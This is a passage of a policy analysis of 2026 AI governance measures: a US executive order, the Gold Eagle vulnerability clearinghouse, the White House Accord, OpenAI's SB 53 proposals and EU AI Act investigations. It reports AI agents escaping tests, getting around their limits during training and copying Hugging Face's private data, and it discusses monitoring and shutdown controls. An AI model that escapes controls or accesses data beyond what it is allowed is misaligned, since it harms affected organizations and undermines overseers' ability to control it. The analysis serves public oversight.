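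Publishing the procedure would reveal little to attackers, since the benchmark could stay secret. It would also let small developers find out whether the review applied to them.

The review could delay defenders' access to the model by up to 30 days. Trusted partners would face no delay if the government did its testing while the developer was still finishing its own. A 30-day delay could use up about a third of a 90-day lead over open-weight models, so it would be worthwhile only if the government's testers found something useful in that time.

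Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each welcomed the order as an important step, which is unsurprising because it imposed no new duties on them.

### Gold Eagle and the limits of CISA's powers

The same White House order does more for cyber defense than for model safety. It directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days, working with the NSA, CISA and willing companies. The government announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

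Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws, checks them with the help of frontier models, and ranks them so that the most urgent are repaired first. It runs inside a platform that CISA already used to coordinate vulnerability reports, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. This was sensible because a new platform would have needed new accounts and procedures. The legal blog Inside Privacy noted that, according to the White House, the clearinghouse had already started receiving reports of flaws from several industries when the government announced it.

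One of its aims is to keep several organizations from scanning the same software. Even within OpenAI alone, more than a third of the Defense Factory's findings were duplicates. When several labs search the same open-source library, a shared record could save its maintainers from reading repeated reports of the same flaw.

But maintainers mainly lack people to write and install patches. A clearinghouse that only delivered reports faster would add to their backlog. The order also covers distributing patches, and Gold Eagle could help most there, for instance by passing on the general-purpose patches that CSIS's strategy paper suggests developers share. Its success should be measured by the time from a flaw's first report to an installed fix.

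A central list of confirmed, unfixed flaws would also be very valuable to a thief. Gold Eagle's operators could reduce the damage from a break-in by letting each participant see only the flaws in its own software and storing working exploits separately.

CISA can require repairs to only some of the systems that need them. The order told it to issue binding directives on the defense of civilian federal systems. If hospital booking software had an urgent flaw, CISA could set a deadline for a veterans' hospital to fix it, because that hospital belongs to the federal government, but it could only warn a private hospital.

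The order tells CISA to make security services, including frontier models where appropriate, easier to get for organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. OpenAI wants to reach much the same organizations with Daybreak. A public program could offer them a choice of suppliers.

The order provided no new money for this, because a president can't appropriate funds. It asked the White House budget office to check whether existing grant programs had money for developing AI that detects vulnerabilities, but that money wouldn't pay technicians to install patches. The order also expanded federal hiring of security specialists, which helps agencies but not private hospitals. Congress would therefore still have to decide on the modernization spending that OpenAI requested in October.

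### The White House Accord

On 29 September, after several labs had disclosed that AI models had escaped from tests, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists xAI among the signatories, but a White House statement in December names SpaceX, another Musk company, in its place.

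*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, partly to ensure that they don't hack other systems. An internal team, then an outside auditor, checks that these controls work. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

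Unlike OpenAI's June plan for evaluations before release, the Accord covers training, when some of OpenAI's agents first learned to get around their limits. But it creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on the following dates (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

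| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and schedule for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the Accord |

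The auditors will start work up to a month before the standards they will check are due. This could be useful if they help make the standards stricter, but they could also spend January waiting for the standards. The auditors have no set date to finish, as Stan notes, and the companies promised only to "aim" for the board meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

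The more basic weakness is that each company writes its own minimum standards. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the Accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. One company could promise to stop a model within 35 seconds of an order, as OpenAI says it now can, another could promise to do so within a day, and both could pass their audits.

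The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which may narrow such differences. An early test will be whether they publish their January standards, which would at least let outsiders compare them. Congress could then turn the best one into law.

The six don't include Microsoft or Amazon, which host models for many other companies, or the Chinese developers of the leading open-weight models. The Accord therefore does little about the inference providers and deployers that OpenAI, three weeks later, wanted to include.

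### OpenAI's request to California

OpenAI had already asked California, on 21 August, to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

The law applies most heavily to AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect their models from theft. If a loss of control causes injury or damage, they generally have 15 days to tell the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. OpenAI wanted the law to also require companies to monitor for break-ins while training and testing models, and to strengthen security throughout development. This fits the lessons of July, because a rule that requires companies to report incidents does little if nobody is monitoring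 the tests.

Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, objected that large companies can afford to comply with such rules more easily than their smaller competitors. OpenAI has said that its new safeguards took substantial engineering work and delayed its research.

Two weeks later, in what amounts to a reply, Lehane wrote that frontier safety rules should apply only to the few well-funded labs that build the most capable systems. He would exempt startups and researchers far from the frontier, and obligations would grow with a model's capabilities and risks.

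This answers the objection for most small companies, but not for a company that has just grown large enough for the rules to apply. Suppose the isolation and monitoring systems cost $50 million to build, whatever the company's size. That would be 10% of a year's revenue for a company at California's threshold and 0.5% for one with revenue of $10 billion. The extra computing needed for monitoring is a fairer burden because it grows with use. California could ease the fixed cost by phasing in the rules above the threshold or by letting companies share monitoring tools.

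The objection is stronger against the October blueprint, which extends security duties to inference providers, deployers and users. Many of these are small, and Lehane's assurance was about frontier safety rules for labs. A small company that hosts open-weight models competes with OpenAI on price and could find a new security rule expensive. But a break-in at its servers can also do real damage, so exempting it completely would be a mistake. Basic duties such as protecting passwords and keeping logs would cost it little.

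Lehane also announced support for four more California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse. One would set up a way to designate qualified organizations to assess AI risks. Another would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence. Both had passed the legislature and were awaiting the governor's decision. They would help create the pool of qualified auditors that Khan finds missing from the June plan. Congress would lose that benefit if its own law later overrode them without a replacement.

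### The European Commission's investigations

California's law and the European Union's AI Act are the only arrangements now in effect that bind developers. The table compares them with the voluntary American arrangements and the two labs' June proposals.

| Arrangement | Status | Who checks | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's June plan | Proposal | CAISI, and auditors the developer hires | The developer publishes its response and may still release |
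| Anthropic's June plan | Proposal | Government testing regime | The government can block or reverse the release |
| Executive order of 2 June | Voluntary for developers | Federal agencies, with the NSA setting the threshold | The order sets no penalty |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Company staff, a hired auditor and a board committee | The board committee sees that someone fixes the problem |
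| California's SB 53 | In force | State authorities, using companies' disclosures | Penalties for breaking the law |
| EU AI Act | In force | The Commission's AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of yearly sales |

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most powerful models, has been able to enforce the Act against their developers since 2 August. At first, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave it documents about the summer's incidents. It found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarizes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

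Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' answers. It also wants to know whether the agents affected any organizations based in the EU.

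The Act's exemption for research activities is the main legal obstacle. Some lawyers argue that it covers the incidents because they happened during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The exemption seems to fit Internal Model 1, the research model, fairly well. It may not fit GPT-5.6 Sol as well, because that model was already available to customers when its agents copied Hugging Face's private data. The Commission could argue that a developer has to manage the risks of a model on the market wherever it runs, including in the developer's own tests. OpenAI could answer that the version it tested was a different system because it had fewer safeguards than the version it sold.

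The possible fines are large but might not change companies' behavior much. A company with yearly sales of $30 billion would face a maximum fine of $900 million, less than an amount Mowshowitz already considers too small. An order to monitor every test could do more to prevent another break-in than a fine of that size, if the Commission had the staff to check.

If the lawyers are right about the exemption, the European law has a gap much like the one in OpenAI's June wording on incidents. A developer would have to assess a model's risks carefully before selling it, but might have no obligations to the public while an agent with fewer safeguards attacked a company from inside a test. The Commission could ask for a change in the law, but that would take years. In the meantime, Europeans would depend on the monitoring that the labs have promised to do themselves.
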